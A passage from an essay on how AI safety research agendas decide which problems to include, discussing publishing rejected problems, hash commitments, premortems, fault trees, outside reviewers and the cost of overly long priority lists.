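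A list of rejected problems, with a sentence of explanation for each, would let a critic tell a decision from an oversight. Conservation scientists already keep the information they would need to compare rejected issues with published ones. O'Brien and colleagues have done something close to this for AI by publishing scores for low-ranked areas as well as high-ranked ones. Someone could check in ten years whether the high-ranked areas became more important than the others. Publishing rejected problems makes the choices easier to grade, but there is no good evidence yet that it leads to better choices. Some entries might also give criminals ideas, and a company could fear that a lawyer would later use the list to prove that it knew of a danger.

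An organization can also put a secret list on record. The AI Security Institute could run its full agenda through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if someone alters even one letter. It could publish the code now and the agenda in 2036, and anyone could then confirm that the text was the original.

### Looking for gaps before publication

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. An agenda's writers would each imagine that it is 2036 and everyone is criticising the agenda for one omission, then write down what that omission was. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 2010) tested the method on students who were assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their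 confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. That is useful against overconfidence, but the experiment could not show whether the students had found the faults that would have mattered.

The AI Security Institute uses more formal methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault trees, to work out how people could lose control of an AI system. The Singapore contributors note that such methods are still uncommon in AI. These methods help people work through the causes they have thought of, but a neat diagram can hide the ones they have missed, as Fischhoff and colleagues' incomplete fault tree did.

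Outsiders may notice more, especially if they have different interests. Pistono and Yampolskiy did with misuse, and the letter writers did at Asilomar. Shah and colleagues apply the same principle to testing. They want the people who attack a safeguard to be separate from those who built it, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

The timing of the outsiders' contributions also matters. For both Singapore documents, organisers sent participants a draft and asked for comments. Readers of a tidy draft are in much the same position as people looking at an incomplete fault tree, so it would be better to ask them for their own lists first. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* that people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas produced more ideas than groups who talked together. Anthropic's researchers came closer to this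 when they asked colleagues to write separate descriptions, but everyone they asked was on the same team.

Authors can keep looking for omissions after they publish. The Singapore contributors cite a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. This is promising, but the researchers already knew which subject to look for. A fairer test would be to list every subject that forum users were discussing more often at the time and count how many became serious problems.

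### The cost of long lists

All these methods add problems to an agenda, and an agenda that accepts every suggestion no longer helps people choose what to work on. Giving each of the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey the $10 million they asked about would cost $1.05 billion over two years. A funder with $50 million could support only five, so ranking the existing areas would help it more than adding another.

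Long lists are also harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues' experts were spread so thinly that some areas got only three ratings, and the researchers had to leave areas with fewer out of the analysis. If the same number of ratings had been spread over 20 areas, each would have had about five times as many.

Lists grow partly because removing a subject may upset the people who work on it. The 2026 Singapore document keeps the original three main areas and adds a fourth. Its contributors did say which priorities had become more pressing since 2025, which helps readers who can't follow them all. They could also limit the number of top priorities, so that anyone who wanted to add one would have to say which it should replace. The replaced problem could move to the list of rejected ones, with the date and the reason.
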